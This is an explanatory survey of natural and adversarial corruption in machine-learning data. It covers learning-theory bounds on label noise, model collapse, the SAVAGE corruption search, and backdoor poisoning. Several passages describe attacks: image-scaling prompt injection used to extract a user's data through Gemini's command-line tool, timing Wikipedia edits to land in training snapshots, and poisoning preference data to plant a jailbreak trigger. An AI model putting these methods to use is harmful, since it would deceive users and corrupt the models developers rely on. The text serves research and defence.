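Resizing also gives attackers an opportunity, because many methods ignore most of the pixels. Shrinking a picture from 1,000 × 1,000 pixels to 100 × 100 by copying the nearest pixel uses only one pixel in a hundred. By altering those pixels, an attacker can make a picture that looks normal at full size but becomes a different one when shrunk. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this would work even against a network that resisted adversarial examples. Unlike stickers on a stop sign, a scaling attack can change the relation between the label and the model's input. The model could receive a flawless picture of some other sign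 while the correct answer is still "must stop".

The attack can also poison training data, as *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes, and people who inspect the images at full size won't see the change. More recent attacks hide written instructions in images. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits used such an image to extract a user's data through Google's Gemini command-line tool. *Chameleon* (2025) reports success rates of 87–91% against models that process both images and text, with about 12 to 16 queries per attack. A model may read hidden text without acting on it, so *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes. Displaying the image at the size the model receives would expose the change,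 and area scaling, which averages all the pixels, helps prevent the attack.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and human preferences

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text. Here X is a stretch of text and Y is a word the model must predict, so a false sentence changes P(Y|X) for its topic. Wikipedia is a common source, and developers use snapshots of it instead of the live site. English Wikipedia makes these snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Carlini and colleagues found that editors took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a false edit made at a random time has only about a 0.7% chance of being live when a snapshot copies the page. But the copying follows a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimate that at least 6.5% of well-timed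 edits would get into the snapshot if Wikipedia did not block the attacker first. Editors may reverse such an edit within the day, but the snapshot still contains it. Holding each snapshot back for a day and then applying trusted moderators' corrections would remove most of these edits.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, which may be unrepresentative even if every label is correct. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their ultrasound model on handheld images from two patients, it became less accurate. Fine-tuning on images from up to 27 patients did not significantly improve on the original model.

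Many developers also train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's input is a question with its candidate answers, and the label is the preferred answer. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, four of which test judgments of this kind. They flagged items on which stronger models agreed with the official answer less often than weaker ones did. Other AI models judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. One official answer wrongly stated that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings, an error Land and Bikel attribute to an automatic judge that favoured longer answers. One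 reward model agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers, possibly because its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or its developers tuned it to them.

Annotators can also mislabel preferences on purpose. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates an annotator who adds a secret phrase to some questions and prefers the harmful answer. The trained language model complied with harmful requests containing the phrase, but the attack required poisoning about 5% of the preference data. The harmful choices would be obvious to anyone who reviewed these comparisons, so the attack depends on nobody reviewing them.

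### Inputs at deployment

A new device can shift the inputs even if the preprocessing is correct. The ultrasound model's average error was 2.3 mm on hospital images. On handheld-probe images from 18 patients, it was 16.1 mm, even with the better resizing method. The change is mainly in P(X), but part of the apparent increase in error comes from the reference measurements, which the sonographer took on a different machine. The model's error was 10.5 mm when measured against a person's tracing of the same handheld image.

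A clinic that used only the handheld probe would have nothing to compare the model's measurements with. Gao and colleagues could detect the error because the same sonographer had scanned each patient on both machines on the same day. Even so, they excluded 10 of their 28 usable hospital records from the comparison because those records did not match the image.

Evasion also occurs at this stage, when someone puts stickers on a road sign or rewords spam to fool a classifier. A driver may see the stickers without knowing their effect, and the classifier's developers may see only its prediction, with no label to show that it is wrong.

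### Model outputs in later training data

Models' outputs spread across the web, and later models train on them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting degradation model collapse. Rare examples tend to disappear first. Suppose one type of road sign appears in 1 of every 1,000 photographs, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 photographs to train its successor. The probability that none shows the sign is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, the successor learns a P(X) without the sign, and so does any later model trained only on the successor's output.

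Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write the training text for the next version, and repeated the process. Later versions became worse, but the decline was small when each version also trained on 10% of the original data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers usually add new data to the old instead of replacing it. They analysed linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to noisy data. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the squared error after n generations is n times that of the first. If all the earlier data stay in the training set, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the set and adds only 1/n² of the first generation's error. The error after ten generations is then at most 1.55 times the first, instead of 10 times, and it never exceeds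 π²/6, or about 1.64 times. This limit depends on the original data staying in the set and on the set growing with each generation, so it does not apply to developers who collect a fixed amount of fresh web text each time. Average test scores can hide the loss of rare cases, but developers who have kept older data can check whether those cases still appear as often.

People can also publish text in the hope that models will train on it. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers, and some researchers suspect that its intended audience is AI systems. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that only 5% of answers repeated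 disinformation and 8% cited the network. They attributed the citations mainly to a lack of reliable sources on some topics. Chatbots can find such pages by searching the web while they answer, so neither study shows that the articles affected training. If the articles did affect training, they would change P(Y|X) for the topics they cover.

### How early errors spread

Each stage of the pipeline works on the previous stage's output and usually has no cleaner copy to compare it with. A wrong label therefore passes through preprocessing, training and testing as if it were correct, and then into any dataset that reuses it. Land and Bikel found errors from older benchmarks unchanged in newer ones, sometimes in many variants. These copies keep their errors even after the source is corrected, and most researchers still use ImageNet's original 2012 labels despite several rounds of re-annotation.

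Later steps can also concentrate errors. When models do well on a benchmark, researchers often make a harder one by keeping only the examples that models get wrong. This also keeps examples where the model is right but the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested this on ImageNet with 66 classifiers, using Volkov and colleagues' annotations as the truth. All 66 disagreed with the label on the same 1,892 of the 50,000 images. Of those whose labels the annotations could settle, 61% were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% in the full set. The filter kept about 21% of the mislabeled images but only 1.6% of the correctly labeled ones. This corruption is natural because the researchers who build such benchmarks select for wrong labels unintentionally.

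It is harder to establish how much a derived dataset amplifies errors. Volkov and colleagues estimated error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times higher in six test sets derived from ImageNet than in ImageNet itself. The highest ratio was for ImageNet-A, a set of images that an earlier classifier misclassified. But they compared only images on which two strong models agreed, and these may not be typical. In Guo's sample of ImageNet-A, one annotator who could not see the original labels found that 10% of them were wrong, about the same rate as in ImageNet. People checked ImageNet-A's images after the filtering, which may have removed many of the errors.

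| Stage | Natural cause | Adversarial cause | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and collection | Images vanish or change after a dataset lists them | The buyer of a lapsed domain replaces its images | P(X), and P(Y\|X) where captions no longer fit; with fixed captions, the attacker changes P(X\|Y) but not P(Y) |
| Labelling | Annotators confuse similar classes | A saboteur enters false labels | P(Y\|X) |
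| Preprocessing and feature computation | Software resizes images differently, or a database join fails | A picture turns into another when software shrinks it | The distribution of the inputs the model receives, and their relation to the label if the content changes |
| Training | Preference labels favour worse answers | An annotator rewards harmful answers to questions with a secret phrase | P(Y\|X); the secret phrase also changes P(X) |
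| Inputs at deployment | A clinic uses a different scanner | Someone puts stickers on a sign | Mainly P(X) |
| Model outputs in later training data | Rare examples disappear from generated data | Websites publish false claims for models to learn | The rare part of P(X); false claims change P(Y\|X) |

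## Why can a learner tolerate more random error than malicious error?

A learner can find an accurate classifier even if 40% of its training labels are wrong, as long as it has enough examples and the wrong labels were chosen purely at random. But if an attacker controls 5% of the examples, no amount of data can guarantee an error rate below 5% on every problem. Both results come from learning theory, where the usual standard of success is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which requires the learner, with probability at least 1 − δ, to choose a classifier whose error rate on the clean distribution is below ε. In both results, corruption affects only the training data.

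### Random flips preserve the ranking of classifiers

In random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird proposed in 1988, each label flips with the same probability η, regardless of the example and of the other flips. A classifier disagrees with a recorded label in two cases. If R is its true error rate, the label is correct and the classifier wrong with probability (1 − η)R, and the label is wrong and the classifier right with probability η(1 − R). When both are wrong they agree, because there are only two labels. Adding the two cases gives:

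observed error = η + (1 − 2η) × true error

Suppose one road-sign classifier has a true error rate of 4% and another has 10%. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, their observed error rates are 22.4% and 26%. If 40% are flipped, the rates are 40.8% and 42%, so the better classifier still has the lower observed rate. Diochnos points out that the ranking stays the same for any flip rate η below 1/2, even if none of the available classifiers is perfect. At η = 1/2, each label is equally likely to be right or wrong, and every classifier has an observed error rate of 50%.

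The flips do shrink the differences between classifiers, by a factor of 1 − 2η, so the learner needs more examples to detect them. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set of |H| classifiers, one of which is perfect, by picking the one that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels. On average, the perfect classifier disagrees with a share η of them, and any classifier with a true error rate of ε or more disagrees with at least η + (1 − 2η)ε. The learner cannot choose a bad classifier if every measured rate is within half of that gap, ε(1 − 2η)/2, of its true value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, says that one classifier's rate misses by more than this with probability at most 2exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2), where m is the number of examples. Multiplying by |H| and requiring the result to be at most δ gives a sufficient sample size:

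m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

For 1,000 classifiers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers:

| Share of labels that flip | Observed gap between a perfect classifier and one with 10% true error | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percentage points | 2,120 |
| 0.2 | 6 percentage points | 5,890 |
| 0.4 | 2 percentage points | 53,000 |

Diochnos notes that Laird found a smaller sample size than the formula gives that is still sufficient for noisy labels. It grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². With perfect labels, about 100 examples are enough, because the learner can reject any classifier that makes a single mistake.

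To use the formula, the learner needs an upper limit on η, which it can estimate from the data. The perfect classifier's observed error rate is η, so the lowest observed rate in a large sample is close to η. Diochnos describes a procedure that tries upper limits of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, with a larger sample each time, until the lowest observed rate is clearly below the limit. If the true rate were 0.2, the procedure would probably stop at 3/8, and the sufficient sample size would rise from 5,890 to about 33,900. The increase is never more than 16-fold.

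These results are about how many examples a learner needs, not how much computing time it needs. Finding the classifier that disagrees with the fewest examples can be intractable even for simple rules, such as "the answer is yes if all of these features are present", although other methods can learn such rules efficiently.

### Massart noise

Massart noise is instance-dependent label noise in which each input x has its own flip probability, η(x), of at most some limit η_b below 1/2. Each label still flips at random.

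This can make a worse classifier rank above a better one. Suppose annotators label every daylight photograph correctly but mislabel 40% of the dark ones. Classifier A is wrong on 5% of all photographs, all taken by day, and classifier B is wrong on 10%, all taken at night. A's observed error rate is 5 percentage points higher than a perfect classifier's. B's is only 0.2 × 10 = 2 points higher, because the annotators often make the same mistakes as B, so B looks better than A.

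Under Massart noise, a perfect classifier still has the lowest observed error rate. A classifier with true error ε has an observed error rate at least (1 − 2η_b)ε higher. The formula for the sample size therefore still works with η_b in place of η if the set contains a perfect classifier. But if A and B are the only candidates, the learner will prefer B however much data it has. Massart noise can therefore do harm that random flips cannot, even though nobody is choosing which labels to corrupt.

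### Malicious noise and its limit

In malicious noise, which Valiant introduced in 1985, both the input and the label can change. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, define a learner that receives a clean example with probability 1 − η and any example at all with probability η. That example may even be chosen by an attacker who knows the correct classifier, the clean distribution and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li also had natural faults in mind, such as failing hardware and unreliable transmission equipment, because these may be rare but still corrupt data unpredictably.

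They proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε if the rate of malicious noise is ε/(1 + ε) or higher. Their proof uses four inputs and separate supplies of positive and negative examples. Diochnos's shorter version, which the road signs can illustrate, uses two inputs and a single supply.

Suppose a region has only two kinds of sign. Stop signs make up 95% of the photographs and level-crossing signs make up 5%. The learner is choosing between two rules that agree drivers must stop at a stop sign but disagree about level crossings. The wrong rule has an error rate of 5%, which just misses the target. The attacker submits a mislabeled photograph of a level-crossing sign at every opportunity.

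If the attacker controls one example in 21, or about 4.8%, then a dataset of 2,100 examples contains, on average:

- 1,900 stop signs with the correct label
- 100 level-crossing signs with the correct label
- 100 level-crossing signs with the wrong label, all from the attacker.

Half of the level-crossing signs are therefore labeled "must stop" and half "need not stop", whichever rule is correct. Both rules produce the same distribution of training data, so the learner's choice can't depend on which one is true. If it chooses correctly 95% of the time when drivers must stop at level crossings, it will choose wrongly 95% of the time when they need not. Doubling the dataset doesn't help, because it only changes the count from 100 of each label to 200 of each.

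If the target error is ε and an attacker controls a fraction η of the examples, correct examples of the rare sign arrive at a rate of (1 − η)ε and wrong ones at a rate of η. The two rates are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). An attacker who controls more examples than this can make the extra ones correct, so higher values of η are no easier for the learner. For a target error of 10%, the limit on η is about 9.1%.

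Random flips at the same rate would do little damage. The 2,100 examples would include about 105 level-crossing signs, and only about five of those would have the wrong label.

The limit applies to learners that must succeed on every distribution, and the proof uses a distribution that favours the attacker. If level-crossing signs made up 30% of the photographs, the attacker would need to control about 23% of the examples to produce a tie. The proof also assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer for the same input. If the signs made up 5% of the photographs, a classifier that tossed a coin for each one would mislabel about half of them, for an error rate of 2.5%. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, note that randomised classifiers can improve on the limits for deterministic ones.

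Kearns and Li also showed that, with enough examples, a learner that minimises disagreements with its training data can tolerate any rate of malicious noise below ε/4, which is 1.25% for a target error of 5%. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to ε/Δ² + d/Δ, where Δ is how far the noise rate is below the information-theoretic limit and d measures the complexity of the set of classifiers, so halving Δ quadruples the first term.

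### What gives the attacker the advantage

An attacker may be able to choose the new labels, change the inputs or pick which examples to corrupt. Diochnos's comparison of noise models lets us consider these powers separately.

An attacker gains little from controlling only the labels. In malicious classification noise, the attacker receives a randomly chosen share η of the examples and can flip any of their labels, but cannot change the inputs. Diochnos presents a theorem by Sloan that a sample size sufficient for random flips is also sufficient here. The proof starts with a dataset in which all of these labels are flipped, then lets the attacker restore some of them. Each restored label gives the perfect classifier one fewer disagreement with the data. A bad classifier also has one fewer disagreement if it classifies that example correctly, and one more if it doesn't. The perfect classifier's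 lead over the bad one therefore either stays the same or grows by two, so the attacker does the most damage by flipping every label, which is equivalent to random noise.

This argument requires the learner's set to contain a perfect classifier. Suppose instead that it contains only two classifiers, with true error rates of 4% and 10%, and that they never err on the same photograph. An attacker who can change the labels on a random 40% of examples could choose to flip only those that the worse classifier gets wrong. The worse classifier's observed error rate would then fall from 10% to 6%, while the better one's would rise from 4% to 8%. Random flips at the same 40% rate would have preserved the ranking.

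Changing the inputs helps the attacker far more. In the example with two signs, the attacker could corrupt about 100 examples, but only about five of them originally showed a level-crossing sign. Without changing inputs, the attacker could have mislabelled only those five. By replacing the photographs, the attacker turned all of the examples into false evidence about level crossings.

An attacker who can choose which examples to corrupt can succeed by changing only their labels. Of 2,100 clean examples, about 105 show level-crossing signs, and flipping 53 of their labels gives the wrong label a majority among them. This corrupts 2.5% of the dataset, about half of what malicious noise requires.

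Diochnos gives a similar attack that works on a less contrived distribution. Each input is a string of zeros and ones, all strings are equally likely, and the correct label depends only on the number of ones. A learner that minimises disagreements labels each string by majority vote among the training examples with the same number of ones. The attacker selects a group of counts that together cover slightly more than ε of the strings, then flips just over half of the training labels at each of those counts. With long enough strings and enough data, a budget slightly above ε/2 is enough to push the learner's error above ε.

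For strings of 1,600 digits, for example, the six most common counts cover about 11.9% of all strings. An attacker who flips about 6% of the labels can make the learner wrong on all of those strings, so its error rate is at least 11.9%. If 40% of the labels were flipped at random instead, the correct label would still be in the majority at each of these counts, given enough data. Diochnos calls this kind of attack "catastrophic", which accurately describes its effect on the learning guarantee, but the error rate is only about twice the share of labels the attacker flipped.

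A poisoning attacker's fixed budget matters much less than the ability to choose which examples to corrupt. If chance corrupts each of 10,000 examples with probability 5%, the number corrupted will usually be between 456 and 544. A fixed budget of 500 removes this variation but doesn't make any single corruption more harmful.

The table shows the highest corruption rate at which a learner could guarantee an error rate below 5% on every distribution, assuming that the classifiers are deterministic and that the set of classifiers includes a perfect one.

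| Model | Who picks the examples | What can change | Rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance | Labels, which always flip | 50% |
| Massart noise | Chance, with different odds for different inputs | Labels, which always flip | 50% for every input |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance | Labels, as the attacker chooses | 50% |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Inputs and labels | 4.8% |
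| Label poisoning | The attacker | Labels | 2.5% |
| Nasty noise | The attacker | Inputs and labels | 2.5% |

### Malicious noise and nasty noise

Under nasty noise, the attacker sees the whole dataset and picks which examples to replace. Blanc and colleagues compare it with malicious noise. With unlimited computing time, the best error rate a deterministic classifier can guarantee is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise, so letting the attacker pick the examples roughly doubles the error rate.

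The comparison is more complicated for efficient algorithms, whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. Blanc and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious noise on every distribution, then an efficient algorithm can also learn under nasty noise at the same noise rate, η. They call this a "strong equivalence", but the guaranteed error rate rises from ε to slightly more than ε(1 − η) + η. At a noise rate of 4.8%, a guarantee of 5% error would become about 9.6%.

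The equivalence fails for algorithms that only have to work on a single known distribution. Blanc and colleagues show that the tolerable rate of malicious noise can then exceed that of nasty noise by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, there is a learning problem that an efficient algorithm can solve with malicious noise at some rate η, but on which no efficient algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at η/100. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Blanc and colleagues built these problems from cryptographic tools, so the result does not imply that ordinary learning problems have such large gaps.

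The algorithm that withstands malicious noise in this construction looks for contradictory pairs, in which the same input appears with both labels. The attacker must have supplied at least one example in each pair, which reveals something about what the attacker did. Many algorithms ignore such pairs, because the two labels cancel out. For these algorithms, the gap between malicious and nasty noise tolerance is much smaller. If one of them tolerates malicious noise at rate η, an efficient learner can tolerate nasty noise at any rate below η/2.

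### Estimating an average

The contrast between random and malicious error also appears in the simpler problem of estimating an average. Suppose sensors measure the height of a 5 m bridge, and their errors are symmetric with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The average of 100 readings will typically be off by about 1 cm, and the average of 10,000 by about 1 mm.

Now suppose that 5% of the readings come from someone who always reports 7 m. As the readings accumulate, the average approaches 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 7 = 5.1 m, which is 10 cm too high. If that person reported 25 m instead, the average would be 1 m too high. This is an example of Huber's contamination model, which *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) writes as (1 − η)D + ηE, where D is the clean distribution and E is any distribution the attacker chooses.

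The median, the middle reading when all the readings are sorted, is much harder to move. If the honest errors follow a normal distribution, false reports raise the median by only about 0.7 cm, whether they are of 7 m or 25 m. But no method can guarantee a smaller error, even with unlimited readings, for much the same reason that no learner could settle the rule for level crossings. If two bridges differ in height by 1.3 cm, their honest readings have nearly the same distribution. An attacker at the lower bridge can add readings that are more common at the higher one, and an attacker at the higher bridge can do the reverse. If each controls 5% of the readings at their bridge, they can make the two distributions identical. Any estimate will then be off by at least about 0.7 cm for one of the bridges.

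Natural errors can be as persistent as an attack if they all point in one direction. A faulty sensor that reported 7 m for 5% of the readings would shift the average by the same 10 cm, while false readings spread evenly around 5 m would cancel out. An attacker, however, can choose the direction and size of the errors.

### Does it help to see the data first?

The person who reports 7 m can decide to do so before anyone has measured the bridge. Theorists call such an attacker oblivious. An adaptive attacker sees the sample before deciding what to corrupt. Flipping exactly 201 of 400 level-crossing labels, as in the earlier poisoning example, requires an adaptive attacker. But an oblivious attacker who flips each label with probability 55% will produce a wrong majority about 97.5% of the time. This takes 220 flips on average, only about 19 more than the adaptive attacker needs.

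Blanc and Valiant (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. Suppose an algorithm needs n examples to succeed against an oblivious attacker. To withstand the corresponding adaptive attacker, it can collect a larger dataset and run on n examples drawn from it at random. The attacker sees the larger dataset but doesn't know which examples the algorithm will draw, so it can't tailor the corruption to them. The result covers attackers who add, delete or replace examples, and attackers who change only labels.

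The larger dataset may have to be enormous. Blanc and Valiant's bound grows with n⁴ and with the square of the logarithm of the number of values an attacker could change an example to. For a colour photograph of 100 × 100 pixels, the squared logarithm alone is about 28 billion. Far fewer examples may be enough, but the bound is not a practical guide to how many photographs a developer should collect.

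Some problems unavoidably require more examples when the attacker is adaptive. Blanc and Valiant consider estimating how many different values a distribution can produce, when all of them are equally likely and there are at most k. Values repeat more often in a sample when there are fewer possible values, so a learner can use the repeats to estimate the number. If an oblivious attacker deletes examples, roughly √k examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. An adaptive attacker can find the repeats and delete them, which raises the requirement to roughly k. If k is a million, the learner needs about a million examples instead of about a thousand.

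The gap is smaller when testing whether the mean of a normal distribution is zero or some distance from it. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) shows that this test needs more examples against an adaptive attacker than against an oblivious one, even if the attacker can only add data. In some cases, an adaptive attacker raises the number needed from n to about n^(4/3), for example from 1,000 to 10,000. The paper also gives strong evidence that the gap disappears for computationally efficient algorithms.

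When examples can take infinitely many values, letting the attacker see the sample can make an otherwise solvable learning problem impossible. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) study how to estimate a whole distribution from a sample. They construct a class of distributions that a learner can estimate when an oblivious attacker adds examples, but not when an adaptive one does, however large the sample. This doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant, whose bound also becomes infinite when an attacker has infinitely many values to choose from. Lechner and colleagues describe their problem as "somewhat contrived", and data stored in a fixed number of bits can take only finitely many values.

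## How much corrupted training data does it take to do harm?

Errors in real tables often follow a pattern. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns. For each column, they trained a model to predict from the rest of the row whether the value was missing. In 91% of the columns, the predictions had an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines the share of predicted gaps that are real with the share of real gaps that the model finds. Some of these scores may overstate how predictable the gaps are, because a model that always predicts a gap scores about 0.95 in a column that is 90% empty. But if gaps usually follow a pattern, the share of rows with errors is a poor guide to the harm unless one also knows which rows are affected.

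### Searching for the worst plausible pattern

Zhu and colleagues built SAVAGE, which searches for the error pattern that does the most damage to a given pipeline. The user chooses the type of error (missing values, wrong labels or selection bias), limits the share of rows it can affect, and can exclude patterns that seem unrealistic.

SAVAGE describes a pattern of errors with a dependency graph and a corruption template. The graph shows which fields influence an error. For example, an arrow from insurance status to recorded wage means that the chance of a missing wage depends on the person's insurance. The graph doesn't describe how insurance and wages affect each other. The template specifies which rows are at risk and how likely the error is. In one of the paper's examples, a repayment record has a 95% chance of going missing if the applicant belongs to a minority and the lender rejected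 the application, and never goes missing otherwise.

SAVAGE searches at two levels. The upper level chooses which fields the corruption pattern depends on, and the lower level chooses the numerical settings, such as an age range or an error probability. SAVAGE starts with patterns that depend on a single field and tries many settings for each, using earlier results to pick the next one. Every trial corrupts the training data, runs the whole pipeline from cleaning to training, and scores the resulting model on clean test data. SAVAGE then keeps the most damaging patterns, adds one more field to each, and repeats until extra fields do no further damage.

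Because SAVAGE needs only the final score, it works on pipelines that include cleaning tools or decision trees, which most poisoning methods can't handle. It can also search a small sample first. Searching a 1% sample of 3.2 million loan records took less than 20 minutes, and the patterns it found did similar damage when applied to the full data.

### Random and searched patterns compared

Zhu and colleagues compared SAVAGE with random corruption and two poisoning methods on the Adult dataset, which has about 45,000 records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They deleted values from the training data, repaired the gaps with a cleaning tool called BoostClean, and trained a logistic regression model. The table shows the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

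| How the missing values were chosen | 10% of rows | 30% of rows | 50% of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 100 random patterns | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Back-gradient poisoning | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Gradient cancelling | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Random gaps in half of the rows did less damage than gaps placed by a search in a tenth of them. The two poisoning methods use gradients, which measure how small changes to the training data would affect the model, but they pick the rows to change largely at random. They were designed mostly for other kinds of data, such as images, so the comparison probably favours SAVAGE.

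An AUC below 0.5 means the model tends to rank low earners above high earners. An invented example shows how missing values can reverse the relationship a model learns. Of 1,000 people, 400 work long hours and 600 work short hours. High earners make up 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. Suppose 200 people's hours go missing, and a cleaning tool fills every gap with the most common value, "short". If the gaps are random, the repaired data show high earners as 60% of the long-hours group and about 25% of the short-hours group. If all 200 people are high earners who work long hours, the figures become 20% and 40%, and the model learns to associate long hours with low pay.

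The damaging pattern in this example depends on both the label (high or low earnings) and the value that goes missing. SAVAGE's search rules favour patterns of this type. To test the rules, Zhu and colleagues tried all 5,619 possible dependency graphs for missing values in a dataset about employees who resign, using the worst settings SAVAGE could find for each. Of the 1,769 graphs that satisfied the rules, 29% lowered the AUC by at least 0.08, compared with 6% of the rest. All 16 graphs that lowered it by 0.24 or more satisfied the rules.

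Earlier benchmarks mostly left out errors that depend on the label. One of them, Shades-of-Null, tested five hand-written patterns of missing values on Indian diabetes records. With clean data, the model had an F1 score of 0.95. Missing values in 10% of rows lowered this to 0.88 with the hand-written patterns and 0.81 with SAVAGE's pattern. At 30%, the scores were 0.87 and 0.36. SAVAGE's pattern removed values from the records of people with diabetes who had no family history of it and at most two pregnancies, which would make diabetes harder to recognise in the people who seem least likely to have it.

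Natural errors can follow patterns like these. Zhu and colleagues note that a "low-risk" flag in a medical record can lead doctors to order fewer tests, and that loan datasets often lack repayment histories for the people most likely to default. Such errors do as much damage as an attack with the same pattern. Much of the harm researchers attribute to an attacker's skill may therefore come from the pattern of the errors.

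Most natural errors may be less harmful than this. In the test of all 5,619 graphs, 87% lowered the AUC by less than 0.08, even with the worst settings. The census tables show that missing values are related to other fields, but not how often they are related to the label a model has to predict. SAVAGE estimates how bad a plausible error could be, but its users still have to judge how likely that error is.

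### Cleaning tools and prediction intervals

Cleaning tools gave limited protection against the corruption patterns found by search. Zhu and colleagues tested eight tools, from simple averages to systems that select repairs automatically. With most of them, missing values in less than 10% of a single column lowered the AUC by more than 0.05. At 30%, the drop usually exceeded 0.15.

Filling gaps with the median worked worse than filling them with the mean in every experiment, even though the median is less affected by extreme values such as the false bridge heights. In a yes-or-no column, removing enough "yes" answers can switch the median from "yes" to "no", so that every gap is filled with "no", while the mean changes only gradually.

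Wrong labels and selection bias did more damage than the same amount of missing data. On the Adult data, either error in 15% of rows pushed the AUC below 0.6 with every tool tested, which was worse than the effect of missing values in 30% of rows. On the employee data, either error in 25% of rows pushed the AUC below 0.45, about as low as missing values in 50% of rows did.

Methods for making models fairer also performed poorly. Zhu and colleagues searched for ways to mislabel 10% of the Adult data that would make a model treat groups unequally. These errors lowered an ordinary model's F1 score from 0.56 to 0.32 and produced a gap of 0.22 between groups in how reliably it recognised high earners. Fair Sampler, a method designed for wrong labels, reduced the gap to 0.06 but lowered the F1 score further, to 0.20. Reweighing, a standard method not designed for corrupted data, widened the gap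 to 0.49.

Conformal prediction gives a range instead of a single prediction. The range contains the true value with a chosen probability, provided that the data used to set it resemble the data the model is later used on. On clean records from 442 diabetes patients, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 95–96% of the time. After SAVAGE removed about a fifth of the values in one column of the training data, the ranges from a standard method contained the true value 91.7% of the time. Those from a method designed for missing values did so only 89% of the time, so its failure rate roughly doubled. That method assumes that, once the other fields are known, whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value being predicted, but SAVAGE made the gaps depend on it.

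### Random text in pretraining data

Language models learn from so much web text that developers can't inspect it all, and some of it is gibberish from decoding errors and broken pages. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured the harm by training copies of GPT-2, a small language model, on web text mixed with random tokens (words or parts of words). With 5% noise, the model's loss in predicting clean text rose by only about 0.2%. With 20% noise it rose by about 1%, and training longer continued to improve the model.

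Ru and colleagues explain this by assuming that gibberish and real text never share a context. Under that assumption, the noise adds new inputs but leaves P(Y|X) unchanged for ordinary text. The model also learns little from the noise, because nothing in a random sequence helps predict the next token.

The noise could do harm that the small change in loss doesn't reflect, but the evidence is mixed. On four text-classification tests, simple classifiers built on the models averaged about 71% accuracy at every noise level from 0 to 20%. When the noise came from a narrow range of tokens, the average fell to 69.8%, even though this noise raised the loss by less. A slightly more complex classifier showed no such drop.

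Noise can also make training fail completely. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens into the middle of documents and trained each model 20 times. No run failed without noise, but some runs with noise diverged, meaning that the loss rose sharply and did not recover. Divergence was more common when the noise used only five different tokens than when it used the full vocabulary of 200,000, but it made little difference which five. Real noise often has a small vocabulary, such as the digits and lower-case letters in computer-generated codes.

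Larger models diverged more often, mainly because they had more layers. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise. Zhang and colleagues left out a common method of stabilising training, so these rates may not apply to commercial models. Developers may be able to reduce the harm from noise. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) lowered the final loss by first training models briefly on artificial sequences.

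### Counting poisoned documents

A backdoor is much harder to notice than a diverging run, which is expensive but visibly fails. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in image classifiers worked on at least 96.7% of images with the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points, even when 20% of the training data was poisoned. Flipping labels, by contrast, visibly reduced ordinary accuracy.

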